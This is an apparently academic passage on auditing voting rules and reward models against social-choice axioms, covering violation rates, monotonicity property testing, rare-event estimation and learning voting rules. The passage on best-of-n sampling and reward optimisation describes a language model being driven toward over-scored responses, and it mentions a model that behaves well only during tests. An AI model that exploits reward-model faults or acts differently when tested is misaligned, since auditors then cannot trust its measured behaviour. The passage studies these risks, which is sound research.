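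The same simulations, which all had three candidates, produced no violation of monotonicity under Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidates whose Borda scores are average or lower. By the 3/N rule, 16 million tests without a violation would put the violation rate below one in five million. But Plassmann and Tideman point out that Nanson's rule does violate monotonicity when there are four candidates, which no number of three-candidate tests could have revealed.

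The measured violation rate depends heavily on where the test cases come from. The table gives the share of cases in which a rule violated the Condorcet principle. *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* (Xia, 2021) used 315 election profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) used 182 American elections in which nobody won a majority in the first round.

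| Rule | Simulated elections, a million voters (Plassmann and Tideman) | PrefLib profiles (Xia) | American elections (Graham-Squire and McCune) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0.30% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Borda | 2.6% | 7.6% | not tested |
| Plurality (most first places wins) | 4.5% | 3.2% | not tested |

Borda does better than plurality in the simulations and worse on the real profiles, so which rule does better can depend on the test distribution. Even a small change in the distribution can change a rule's failure rate substantially. In the simulations, Borda's failure rate was 0.8% with ten voters and 6.2% with eleven. With an odd number of voters, a Condorcet winner can win each contest by a single vote, and the Borda rule probably passes over such narrow winners more often. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) examines a different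 failure, in which a candidate with a majority of first places loses. The Borda rule permits this failure, but in 421 American elections it was rare or absent, depending on the version of the rule.

Estimates for monotonicity vary even more. For instant-runoff voting, *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) lists earlier estimates from below 1% to 33%, the highest being for extremely close elections. Graham-Squire and McCune found that extra support could have made the winner lose in three of their 182 elections, or 1.6%. If those elections were a random sample, the exact confidence interval would run from 0.3% to 4.7%. The true count may be higher than three because their code does not try every possible change of ballots.

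One of the three was Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022. Mary Peltola had 75,799 first-place votes, Sarah Palin 58,974 and Nick Begich 53,810. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin. If 6,000 voters who had ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have beaten Peltola. Palin led Begich by 5,164 votes, so more than 5,164 voters would have had to make this change to alter the result. A monotonicity test that moved Peltola up on any single ballot would therefore have passed.

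Plassmann and Tideman likewise found that violations caused by a single voter become negligible in large electorates. One ballot rarely changes the result, so a test that changes one ballot will usually pass even if the rule is badly non-monotonic. The same problem arises when a tester adds one comparison to a dataset of 100,000 and retrains. Testers should report the size of the change they made along with the number of tests passed.

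Xia studied whether a realistic amount of randomness makes such violations negligible. In Xia's semi-random model, an adversary chooses the probabilities behind each voter's ballot, and the ballot is then drawn at random. The answer depends on the axiom. The participation axiom requires that no voter get a better result by not voting. For a wide range of rules, its worst-case violation rate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters, so a hundred times as many voters cut it about tenfold. For the Condorcet principle, the adversary can sometimes make violations almost certain. In one of Xia's examples, plurality nearly always violates the principle in a large electorate, even though the adversary has only two ballot distributions to choose from. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) also finds that a little noise makes violations rare for some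 axioms but not for others.

Xia (2021), in *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion*, proved that under many models of random ballots, including uniformly random ones, every voting rule violates the Condorcet principle or participation with probability at least on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. This bound shrinks as n grows, so with enough voters a rule could pass thousands of random tests of both axioms even though no rule always satisfies both.

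A low violation rate is also not the same as a small distance to the axiom. That distance measures how many of a rule's outputs would have to change for the rule to satisfy the axiom everywhere.

### When a language model seeks high scores

The 3/N limit holds only for the distribution that supplied the test cases. The responses in a test usually come from a language model before it has trained against the reward model, and that training changes which responses it writes. Developers also use best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one.

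Consider a test that draws one response to a prompt and compares it with a reference answer that every voter prefers. The reward model violates unanimity if it scores the drawn response higher. After 3,000 clean tests, a violation rate of 0.1% is still possible. Suppose that the violating responses are badly over-scored, so that any of them beats every ordinary response. The best of 1,000 samples will then be a violating response whenever there is at least one among them, which has a probability of

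1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

A fault that appears once in a thousand random draws could affect most of the responses that best-of-n sampling selects. But if the violating responses scored only slightly above the reference answer and below many others, it would almost never select them. The calculation also assumes a violation rate of 0.1% on the given prompt. If all the violations fell on one prompt in a thousand, the other prompts would have none.

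Training can have a similar effect. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised solution, it weights each response's probability by e^(βr), where β is the optimisation strength and r is the response's reward score. Suppose β is 10, violating responses make up 0.1% of the output before training, and they score 0.5 higher than the other responses, which all have the same score. Training then raises the violating responses' share to 13%. If they score 1 higher, their share rises to 96%.

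An auditor can allow for best-of-n sampling in advance. The selected response can violate the axiom only if at least one of the n samples does, so the rate after selection is at most n times the rate before it. To guarantee a rate below 1% for the best of 1,000, the original rate has to be below one in 100,000, which takes 300,000 clean tests. The auditor can instead test the selected responses directly, which takes only 300 clean tests for the same guarantee. Each of these tests uses 1,000 samples, so the language model writes 300,000 responses either way. Direct testing is still better when establishing the voters' preferences is the expensive part, because they have to judge only 300 responses. After further training, the auditor must repeat the tests on the new model's responses.

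### Estimating rates too small to observe

If the violation rate is far below 1/N, nearly every run of N tests is clean, and we cannot use the results to distinguish a rate of, say, one in a billion from zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the task of estimating such small rates low probability estimation. They argue that rare inputs matter because a system may handle far more inputs in use than in training, and because a change in the distribution can make rare inputs common. For a model that might behave well only during tests, they suggest a test distribution wide enough to give every possible input at least a small probability. Even a very low failure rate on that distribution would then be worth measuring.

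Importance sampling is the standard method for estimating the rate of rare violations. The tester draws cases from a second distribution that produces more violations, and weights each violation by the ratio of its probability under the original distribution to its probability under the second one. Suppose each violation is 10,000 times as likely under the second distribution. If 10% of the draws are violations, the estimated original rate is 0.1/10,000, or one in 100,000. A thousand draws from the second distribution would contain about a hundred violations, while a thousand from the original would probably contain none.

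Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate how often a language model answers a given query harmfully. To get the second distribution, they adjusted the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to make harmful answers more likely. They could then estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. An auditor could use it with a check for axiom violations in place of the judge of harm. The method requires access to the language model's weights, and any mistakes by the judge carry over into the estimate. The samples must also include some violations. If the second distribution misses one kind entirely, the estimate will usually be too low, and the auditor couldn't tell from the sample.

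Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no examples of the rare output. It splits the activations from each of n inputs into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This produces n² artificial cases, or more than four billion from 65,536 inputs. But uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, in which case some of the combinations are unrealistic. Importance sampling gave better estimates than this method in tests on small language models with one to four layers, for outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

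That comparison included a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the correction. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often returned zero, while recombining activations overestimated their probabilities. The paper also added a third method, multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one case in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for six thresholds, the final probability is one in a million. At each stage, the method discards the cases below the threshold, copies the rest and varies the copies at random.

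Splitting might suit reward models well, because the difference between two scores measures how close a pair is to a reversal. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, it was less biased than recombining activations, but its errors varied more from one output to another. Their ranking of the methods depends on whether an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. It often is in a safety audit, which favours the method that tends to overestimate. Their version of splitting varies activations instead of text, so some of the cases it counts may not correspond to any possible input. They describe the results as estimates, not certified limits. Even the true probabilities in these tests are uncertain, because a probability of one in a billion rests on about four occurrences in 4.3 billion samples.

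Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst cases in a sample. For each test query, they measure p, the probability that the model responds in some unwanted way. For the ten queries with the highest p, they plot −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of the fraction of queries with a p at least that high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line, which they extend to larger numbers of queries. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

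To use this method, an auditor of reward models would need to score how close each case came to a violation, because a list of passes provides no trend to extrapolate. The forecast also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data, which Jones and colleagues checked over at most three orders of magnitude. It further assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That assumption fails if the audit draws its cases from a language model's responses and the language model is then trained against the reward model.

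## Property testing: random samples against chosen queries

Property testing is the study, within theoretical computer science, of how few of a function's outputs a tester needs to tell functions that have some property from functions that are far from having it. Monotonicity is one of the most studied properties, and the theorems about it bound the number of elections an auditor needs to test a two-candidate voting rule for that axiom. The number grows roughly with the square root of the number of voters if the auditor can choose the ballots, but exponentially if the ballots are random.

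*Testing Monotonicity* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1999) defines a tester as a randomised algorithm that receives a distance ε and some outputs of an unknown function. The tester must accept with probability at least 2/3 if the function has the property. It must reject with probability at least 2/3 if the function is ε-far from the property, meaning that every function with the property differs from it on at least a fraction ε of the inputs. For functions in between, the tester may accept or reject.

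A query tester chooses its inputs, while a random-sample tester gets the function's outputs only on inputs drawn at random. A tester with one-sided error never rejects a function that has the property, so a rejection proves that the function violates it. Running such a tester three times independently, and rejecting if any run rejects, cuts the chance of missing an ε-far function from 1/3 to 1/27.

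### Distance and violation rate

Suppose n people each vote for candidate 1 or candidate 0. A profile is then a string of n bits, and a voting rule is a Boolean function that assigns a winner to each of the 2^n strings. The rule is monotone if candidate 1 never goes from winning to losing when voters switch to candidate 1. With two candidates, this is exactly the monotonicity axiom.

Two faulty rules for 100 voters serve as examples. The contrarian rule elects whichever candidate the first voter votes against. The gap rule elects candidate 1 if that candidate gets 50 votes or at least 52, but not 51.

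Under the contrarian rule, any two profiles that differ only in the first voter's vote violate the axiom. The 2^100 profiles form 2^99 such pairs, and correcting each pair requires changing at least one of its two results, so the distance from monotonicity is 50%. No rule can be further away, because every rule elects one of the two candidates on at least half of the profiles, and always electing that candidate is monotone. The gap rule's distance is 7.8%, the share of profiles with exactly 51 votes for candidate 1. *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* (Minzer, 2025) restates the general result that the distance equals the largest possible number of violating pairs with no profile in common, divided by 2^n.

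The violation rate tells a different story. Of all pairs of profiles that differ in one vote, 1% violate the axiom under the contrarian rule, because only one pair in a hundred involves the first voter. Under the gap rule, 8.0% do. The rule that is much further from monotone has the lower violation rate. Goldreich and colleagues proved that for every Boolean function

distance / n ≤ violation rate ≤ 2 × distance

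and that both limits are attainable up to constant factors. With 100 voters, a violation rate of 0.1% is compatible with any distance from 0.05% to 10%.

This gap does not arise for axioms that each profile satisfies or violates by itself, such as the Condorcet principle. An auditor could correct each faulty result separately, so the distance is the share of profiles with a faulty result. Random profiles work well here because, if that share is at least 10%, eleven of them include a violation with probability above 2/3, however many people vote.

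Even with these axioms, a rule can be very close to satisfying one and still have a serious fault. With two candidates and 100 voters, unanimity restricts the result on only two profiles, those where everybody votes the same way. A rule that elected the candidate nobody voted for on both profiles would still be within 2/2^100 of satisfying unanimity. Property testing accepts this weakness because ruling out such faults would take too many queries. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) studies a related axiom for auctions and shows that with n bidders and two possible bids each, detecting a single hidden violation takes on the order of 2^n queries.

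### Changing one vote at a time

Goldreich and colleagues' tester for monotonicity is now called the edge tester. The name comes from drawing the profiles as corners of an n-dimensional cube, where an edge joins any two profiles that differ in one vote. The tester repeats the following steps.

1. Pick a profile at random and find the winner.
2. Pick a voter at random, switch that voter's vote and find the winner again.
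3. Reject the rule if the candidate who gained the vote won before the switch and lost after it.

If no repetition leads to a rejection, the tester accepts. It never rejects a monotone rule, so its error is one-sided.

The number of repetitions follows from the left half of the inequality above, which Goldreich and colleagues proved by repairing the faulty rule. They went through the voters one at a time, and wherever two profiles differed only in that voter's vote and violated the axiom, they swapped the two results. These swaps remove all violations between such profiles and never increase the number for any other voter, so the rule is monotone after the last voter. Each swap changes two results, so the repair changes at most twice as many results as there were violating pairs at the start. There are n · 2^(n−1) pairs of profiles that differ in one vote. If a share v of them violate the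 axiom, the repair changes at most v · n · 2^n results, and the distance is at most v · n.

A rule that is ε-far from monotone therefore has a violation rate of at least ε/n, and about 1.1n/ε pairs are enough to find a violation with probability 2/3. For 100 voters and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,100 pairs, or 2,200 elections.

The edge tester is a query tester even though it picks its pairs at random, because it makes the second profile by changing one vote in the first. The same is true of any monotonicity test that edits a profile and compares the results. The 3/N rule limits the violation rate in these tests, and the inequality converts that into a limit on the distance. After 3,000 pairs with no violations, the violation rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, so with 100 voters the distance is below 10%. With 10,000 voters, the same 3,000 pairs would give no useful limit on the distance,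 because 10,000 times 0.1% is far above the maximum distance of 50%.

### Changing several votes at once

The edge tester is slow on the contrarian rule because it rarely picks the first voter. A tester that switches several votes to the same candidate at once is more likely to include that voter. But this tester could miss the fault in the gap rule, where candidate 1 loses with 51 votes and wins again with 52. The table shows how often a violation appears when a tester starts from a random profile of 100 votes and switches some of candidate 0's votes to candidate 1.

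| Rule | Distance | 1 vote switched | 8 votes switched | 1, 2, 4 or 8 votes, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian | 50% | 1% | 8% | 3.75% |
| Gap | 7.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 2.0% |

The last column follows the path tester in *On Monotonicity Testing and Boolean Isoperimetric type Theorems* (Khot, Minzer and Safra, 2015), which picks the number of switched votes at random from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to about √n. One of these lengths will suit the rule's fault reasonably well, so the tester can be run without first identifying the kind of fault. Much longer moves would not help, because a random profile of n votes is usually within about √n votes of an even split. Switching many more than √n votes in one direction therefore leads to lopsided profiles, which make up a tiny share of the total.

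Khot and colleagues proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, each pair reveals a violation in an ε-far rule with probability at least about ε²/√n, so about √n/ε² queries are enough. The edge tester needs about n/ε queries, which is fewer only when ε is below 1/√n. For 10,000 voters and a distance of 10%, the formulas give 10,000 queries for their tester and 100,000 for the edge tester, before constants and logarithmic factors.

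Both testers are non-adaptive, meaning they fix all their queries in advance. For years, nobody could rule out that an adaptive tester, which picks each profile after seeing the earlier results, would need far fewer queries. The best lower bound for adaptive testers was about n^(1/3). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) almost closed the gap in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^{1/2} queries*. They proved that for every constant c above 0 there is a distance from monotonicity at which any tester needs on the order of n^(1/2−c) queries, even if it is adaptive and may sometimes reject a monotone rule.

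Their proof builds on an earlier construction by Aleksandrs Belovs and Eric Blais. In voting terms, the construction starts with a huge number of random coalitions of about √n voters each. A coalition's region consists of the fairly even profiles in which all its members vote for candidate 1 and no other coalition votes unanimously for candidate 1. Each region has one secret voter, drawn at random, whose choice wins throughout the region in the monotone version of the rule and loses throughout it in the faulty version.

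To tell the versions apart, a tester must find two profiles in the same region that differ in the secret voter's vote. Switching many more than √n votes away from candidate 1 would probably break up the coalition, and switching that many towards candidate 1 would make the profile too lopsided. The tester can therefore check only about √n of the n voters with each query, which suggests that it needs about √n queries.

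The argument has a gap because a tester can first identify many voters outside the coalition and then use their votes to balance a much larger change elsewhere. This finds the secret voter of a region with only about n^(1/4) queries. Chen and colleagues prevented this by nesting regions many levels deep.

In their theorem, the distance shrinks as c approaches 0, which left open whether a much faster tester might exist for some fixed distance, such as 0.1%. A month later, Minzer ruled this out for a small enough fixed distance. The method applies a voting rule to many separate copies of the electorate and combines the results with a monotone rule. This turns a slightly faulty rule into a very faulty one but keeps a monotone rule monotone.

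The testers use close to the minimum number of elections, so choosing each election based on earlier results can save an auditor little as the number of voters grows. The auditor can therefore run all the elections at the same time.

### When the profiles are random

Now suppose an auditor cannot choose the ballots and can only observe elections that other people have held. With one-sided error, the auditor may reject the rule only with proof that it violates monotonicity. That proof requires two comparable profiles, meaning that everyone who votes for candidate 1 in one also does so in the other. If no two profiles in the sample are comparable, the auditor cannot reject the rule, because some monotone rule agrees with all the results.

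In two random profiles, a single voter's votes violate a given order with probability 1/4, so the order holds across all n voters with probability (3/4)^n. With 100 voters, two random profiles are comparable in either order with probability about 6 in 10^13. A sample of s profiles contains about s²/2 pairs, so the auditor would need about 1.8 million profiles to expect even one comparable pair. Under the contrarian rule, a comparable pair violates the axiom only a third of the time, because the first voter's vote has to differ between the two profiles. The auditor would therefore need about 3 million random profiles to expect one violation, while the edge tester would expect one after 100 pairs.

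Black (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Sample-Based Testing and Learning of k-Monotone Functions*, uses this argument to show that random-sample testers with one-sided error need exp(Θ(n)) profiles. Here Θ(n) means a quantity between two constant multiples of n. Ω, used below, means at least a constant multiple of the expression in parentheses.

Allowing a small risk of false rejection can reduce the number of random profiles needed from 3 million to nine. Under a monotone rule, each voter is on the winning side at least half the time when everyone votes at random. The probability that a given voter loses in all nine random profiles is therefore at most 1/512, and the probability that any of 100 voters does is below 20%. A tester that rejects whenever some voter loses all nine times thus meets the 2/3 standard for monotone rules, and it always rejects the contrarian rule.

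But this shortcut depends on knowing what kind of fault to look for. Black proved that, for all ε below some constant, a tester that must reject every ε-far rule needs exp(Ω(min(√n/ε, n))) random profiles, even if it may sometimes wrongly accept or wrongly reject. This bound is nearly the best possible, because learning the whole rule takes that many random profiles, up to a factor of log n in the exponent.

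Black's proof also uses random coalitions, each with its own region of fairly even profiles. Two profiles from different regions are never comparable, because if they were, the one with more votes for candidate 1 would contain both coalitions and so belong to neither region. The results in one region can therefore be chosen freely without affecting monotonicity in another.

The proof then compares two ways of filling in the results:

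- In the monotone version, one coin toss decides the winner for an entire region.
- In the faulty version, each profile in a region gets its own coin toss, which creates a large number of violations.

Both versions give the same results outside the regions, and inside them the result for any single profile is a fair coin toss under either version. A tester can tell the versions apart only if two of its random profiles fall in the same region. This is the birthday problem, in which about 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share one of 365 birthdays. With N regions, a match takes on the order of √N profiles.

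The number of regions depends on the size of the coalitions. In an evenly split profile, all w voters in a coalition vote for candidate 1 with probability about 2^(−w), so it takes about 2^w coalitions for a typical profile to contain one that votes this way. Larger coalitions would create more regions and make testing harder. But profiles in the construction have between n/2 and n/2 + ε√n votes for candidate 1, and the extra votes make unanimous coalitions more common. If w were much larger than √n/ε, most profiles near the top of this range would contain several unanimous coalitions and so belong to no region. Setting w to about √n/ε gives roughly 2^(√n/ε) regions, and the square root of that number has the same form as Black's bound.

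The theorem describes how the number grows and does not give a figure for 100 voters. With Black's constants, the construction requires more than two billion voters. But the figure of 1.8 million for one-sided testers comes from a direct calculation and applies to 100 voters. Naik (2026), in *Quantum Copy Complexity of Testing Monotonicity and Other Properties*, still lists the results of Khot and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Black as the best known for ordinary computers.

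Even a large archive of reward models and their training datasets is poor evidence about monotonicity, because two datasets collected separately will almost never differ only by extra support for one response.

### From votes to preference labels

The theorems apply to reward learning if labels are treated as votes. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 comparisons of a response y with other responses to the same prompt. Each label is 1 if the annotator preferred y and 0 otherwise, and the rest of the data stays fixed. Let f be 1 if the trained reward model scores y highest and 0 otherwise. Then f is a Boolean function of the 10,000 labels, and each query to f requires one training run.

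With n at 10,000 and ε at 10%, an audit would take about √n/ε² = 10,000 training runs, before constants and logarithms. This is 100 times √n because of the division by ε². That many runs is infeasible for a large network, but may be feasible for a reward model in which only the last linear layer is trained, since each run is then short.

An auditor can use fewer queries by switching labels in blocks. If the 10,000 labels form 100 blocks of 100, and all the labels in a block change together, the function has only 100 inputs. Any violation found this way is a real violation of the axiom. A pass is weaker evidence than it would be without blocks, because the test covers only datasets in which every block is uniform.

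Testing takes much less work when the tester can query single votes. De, Kar and Sanyal (2026), in *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections*, study a tester that can ask individual voters how they voted. For a fixed number of candidates, if reversing the result would require changing at least a share ε of the votes, the tester can predict the winner with about 1/ε² questions, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the size of the electorate. An auditor could use such a sample to find out which of two responses most annotators prefer, as a Condorcet test requires. Surveying the actual voters can't test monotonicity, because it depends on who would win if the votes were different.

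Three assumptions behind the √n result are problematic in reward learning. The first is that all profiles are equally likely. If coin tosses decide 10,000 labels, y wins between about 4,900 and 5,100 comparisons 95% of the time. If y won 8,000 comparisons in the real data, that count is 60 standard deviations above the mean. Training could therefore violate monotonicity on every dataset that resembles the real one while its distance from monotonicity stayed close to zero.

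Black cites a tester that partly solves this problem. It needs about n^(1/2+o(1)) queries, where the o(1) term vanishes as n grows, and it allows each input to have its own probability distribution, so a label could be 1 with probability 80% rather than 50%. The inputs still have to be independent, and labels from the same annotator or on similar responses are not.

The second assumption is that the output is binary, but a reward model returns a score. An auditor may want to know whether extra support ever lowers y's score, even if y keeps its place. *Isoperimetric Inequalities for Real-Valued Functions with Applications to Monotonicity Testing* (Black, Kalemaj and Raskhodnikova, 2020) shows that, for functions with r possible values, non-adaptive testers with one-sided error need about r√n or n queries, whichever is smaller. With 10,000 labels and at least 100 possible scores, longer moves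 therefore have no advantage.

It also disappears if the auditor tests many responses together. Milionis and Pires studied auctions in which each bidder's allocation must never fall when that bidder alone bids more. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that this condition is necessary and sufficient for some system of payments to make honest bidding optimal. Suppose two bidders each receive an item when both bid low, neither does when both bid high, and only the higher bidder does when their bids differ. The condition holds because neither bidder can lose an item by raising their bid alone. But if both go from low to high at once, both lose their items. A tester that changed several bids together could mistake this for a violation, so it has to compare outcomes that differ in only one bid. Milionis and Pires proved that about n/ε queries are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. The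 same difficulty arises in an audit that requires each response's score to rise with its own support.

The third assumption is that the same input always gives the same output. Training is random, and a tester that rejects after one apparent violation is very sensitive to that randomness. If 1% of training runs return the wrong winner, about 1% of the edge tester's pairs, or 11 in 1,100, would look like violations even under a perfectly monotone procedure. With 100 labels and a distance of 10%, the violation rate to be detected is only 0.1%.

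Taking the majority result of seven runs would reduce an error rate of 1% to about 3 in 10 million, but would take seven times as much computation. It would help less when two responses are nearly tied and the runs split almost evenly. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data, makes the function deterministic, but the test then applies only to training with that seed.

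The definition of a tester allows it to either accept or reject a training procedure that is slightly non-monotone. An auditor might prefer to estimate the procedure's distance from monotonicity, but this is much harder. Non-adaptive testers need a number of queries exponential in some power of n to estimate the distance to within a factor substantially smaller than √n.

### Reading the weights instead

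All these testers treat the function as a black box. If a neural network computes the function, a tester with access to the network could read some of its weights instead. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) develops a theory of such tests, in which each query reveals one weight, for small ReLU networks with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

They call a network (ε, δ)-far from a property if no change to a share ε of its weights makes it agree, on all but a share δ of inputs, with a function that has the property. For networks with one hidden layer, they give testers for two simple functions, the one that always returns 0 and OR, which returns 1 if at least one input is 1. The number of weights these testers read does not depend on the size of the network. But deciding exactly whether a network always returns 0 is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to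 exist. They extend the approach to networks with several layers and outputs, and to all nearly constant functions.

The result depends on measuring errors over uniformly random inputs. In the distribution-free version, the inputs may come from any distribution, which is closer to the situation of an auditor who cares about realistic prompts. Czumaj and Sohler show that even testing whether a function always returns 0 then takes on the order of n^(1−1/k) queries, where n is the number of inputs and k is a parameter of their construction. For large k, this is nearly proportional to n.

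Their definition of distance is also very loose. They prove that under it, every network with one hidden layer is close to either the function that always returns 0 or OR. Both functions are monotone, so a test for monotonicity would have almost nothing to detect.

Reading the weights of one trained reward model cannot reveal a violation of monotonicity either, for the same reason that scoring responses with the model cannot. Reading the weights could reveal a violation only if the network took the ballots as input and returned the winner.

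## Learning a voting rule from examples as a way to audit it

The testers for monotonicity assume nothing about the voting rule, which is partly why they need so many elections. An auditor who has reason to think the rule is simple can instead collect some profiles with their winners, find a simple rule that gives the same winners, and work out mathematically which axioms that simple rule satisfies. The auditor then checks on fresh profiles that the two rules agree.

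If the fitted rule and the real rule agree on 300 fresh random profiles, they differ on less than 1% of all profiles, with 95% confidence. If the fitted rule is monotone, the real rule's distance from monotonicity is then below 1%, because changing its results on the profiles where the two differ would make it monotone. The same fitted rule can be used to test every axiom, including those it violates. If it fails the Condorcet principle on 2.6% of profiles, as Borda did in Plassmann and Tideman's largest simulated elections, the real rule fails it on between 1.6% and 3.6%.

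Procaccia, Zohar and colleagues (2009), in *The learnability of voting rules*, worked out how many examples it takes to fit a voting rule. They wanted to help design rules rather than audit them. In their setting, a designer can name the right winner for any given profile but cannot state the rule behind those choices, so an algorithm looks for a concise rule that makes the same choices. The same mathematics applies if the examples come from a black box.

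### What counts as learning a rule

Procaccia and colleagues use the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner knows a family of voting rules that contains the unknown one. It receives profiles drawn independently from a fixed distribution, each with its winner, and returns a rule from the family. The rule's error is the probability that it elects the wrong winner on a new profile from the same distribution. A family is PAC-learnable if, for every ε and δ above zero, some finite number of examples is enough for the learner to return a rule with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution.

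For a finite family, the calculation behind the 3/N limit gives a sufficient number. A rule with an error above ε matches N random examples with probability below (1 − ε)^N. If the family has |F| rules, the probability that any such bad rule matches all the examples is at most |F| times that. Keeping it below δ takes

N ≥ (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The generalized dimension, also called the Natarajan dimension, is a finer measure of how rich a family of rules is. A family shatters a set of profiles if there are two rules that disagree on every profile in the set and, however the set is split in two, the family contains a rule that matches the first rule on one part and the second rule on the other. Knowing a rule's results on some of these profiles then doesn't help predict which of the two it matches on the rest. The dimension d is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

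Two theorems connect the dimension to the number of examples. When d is at least 8, ε at most 1/8 and δ below 1/4, every learner needs at least d/(16ε) examples. In the other direction, any learner that returns a rule consistent with all its examples succeeds with

(1/ε) · ((σ₁ + σ₂ + 3) · d · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

examples, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the numbers of bits needed to write down a profile and a winner.

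### Fitting a scoring rule

A positional scoring rule gives an alternative α₁ points for each ballot that ranks it first, α₂ for each that ranks it second, and so on. No position earns more points than the one above it. For three alternatives, Borda's scores are 2, 1, 0 and plurality's are 1, 0, 0. The veto rule, with scores 1, 1, 0, elects the alternative that the fewest voters rank last.

Suppose an auditor has two examples, each with five voters. In the first, three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, and the unknown rule elects B. In the second, three rank A, B, C and two rank C, B, A, and the rule elects A. The scores must then satisfy these conditions:

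- 2α₁ + 3α₂ ≥ 3α₁ + 2α₃ + 1 (B beats A in the first election)
- 3α₁ + 2α₃ ≥ 5α₂ (A beats or ties with B in the second)
- α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ α₃ ≥ 0

Comparisons with C add no constraints, because these winners outscore C or beat it on the tie-break under any such scores. Procaccia and colleagues break ties in favour of the alternative with more first places, which is A in both elections, so only B needs a strict lead to win. The added 1 enforces that lead and excludes no rule, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves the winners unchanged.

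The conditions form a linear program small enough to solve by hand. With α₁ = 1 and α₃ = 0, α₂ must be above 1/3 and at most 0.6. Borda (α₂ = 0.5) meets these conditions, but plurality (α₂ = 0) and veto (α₂ = 1) do not.

The same program can prove that no scoring rule fits. Suppose the black box follows the Copeland rule, as idealised reward-model training does when developers replace votes with majority choices. A then wins the first election, which requires α₂ to be at most 1/3. In another election, two voters rank A, B, C, two rank C, B, A, and one ranks B, A, C. B beats each of the others by three votes to two, so Copeland elects B, but a scoring rule elects B only if α₂ is above 1/3. No scores meet both conditions, so these two examples rule out every scoring rule. Procaccia and colleagues note that their algorithm can check, with high probability, whether an unknown rule is a scoring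 rule.

Scoring rules on m alternatives have a generalized dimension of at most m and, with at least four voters and four alternatives, at least m − 3. The upper bound holds because a choice between two possible winners puts one linear condition on the m scores. Among any m + 1 such conditions, at least one depends linearly on the others, so some combination of winners is impossible.

The lower bound uses m − 3 profiles that the family shatters. In each profile, all voters but one rank the alternatives in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The last voter puts x₂ in third place or lower and x₁ immediately below it. When the first two places carry equal scores and the third carries at most half as much, x₂ wins if the last voter's places for x₂ and x₁ carry different scores, and x₁ wins if they carry the same score. The winner in each profile therefore reveals only whether those two adjacent places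 have different scores.

With 20 alternatives the dimension is at least 17, so for an error of 1% every learner needs at least 17/(16 × 0.01), or about 106, examples on some distributions. The general upper bound is much higher. With 100 voters, a profile takes about 6,200 bits to write down, so the bound is 8.6 million examples for δ = 5%. Procaccia and colleagues show that there are at most about (2n + 1)^(m²) different scoring rules for n voters and m alternatives, so the formula for finite families lowers the sufficient number to about 212,000. When each example requires training a reward model, 106 examples may be practical for a small model, but 212,000 are not.

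The dimension does not grow with the number of voters, whereas the number of queries needed to test monotonicity grows roughly with the square root of the number of voters. Learning saves queries by assuming that the unknown rule is a scoring rule. Every scoring rule is monotone, so an auditor who makes this assumption has already assumed monotonicity. The fitted scores matter only for axioms that some scoring rules satisfy and others violate, such as the majority axiom, which holds for plurality but not for Borda. For monotonicity, all the evidence comes from checking the scoring-rule assumption on fresh profiles.

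### Fitting a voting tree

Procaccia and colleagues also studied voting trees, which work like knockout tournaments. Each starting place holds an alternative, the majority decides each contest, and the winner moves up until one alternative is left. The same alternative may appear in several starting places or in none. Some familiar rules can be expressed as voting trees, including the Copeland rule for up to seven alternatives.

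A voting tree is easy to check for the Condorcet principle. A Condorcet winner wins all its contests, so the tree elects that winner if the winner has at least one starting place. Learning the tree is harder, because with 2k + 2 alternatives the family's dimension is at least 2^k. For an error of 1%, the lower bound on the number of examples is therefore 3,200 with 20 alternatives and 6.6 million with 42.

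Learning a small tree takes far fewer examples, because limiting the number of starting places limits the number of possible trees. For 20 alternatives and up to 20 starting places, there are fewer than 10^37 trees, and about 8,700 examples are enough. Finding a tree that fits the examples may still take too long. Procaccia and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete even if the learner knows the tree's shape and only has to fill in the alternatives. In their experiments with 32 alternatives and 20 examples, a standard solver performed much better on chain-like trees than on balanced ones.

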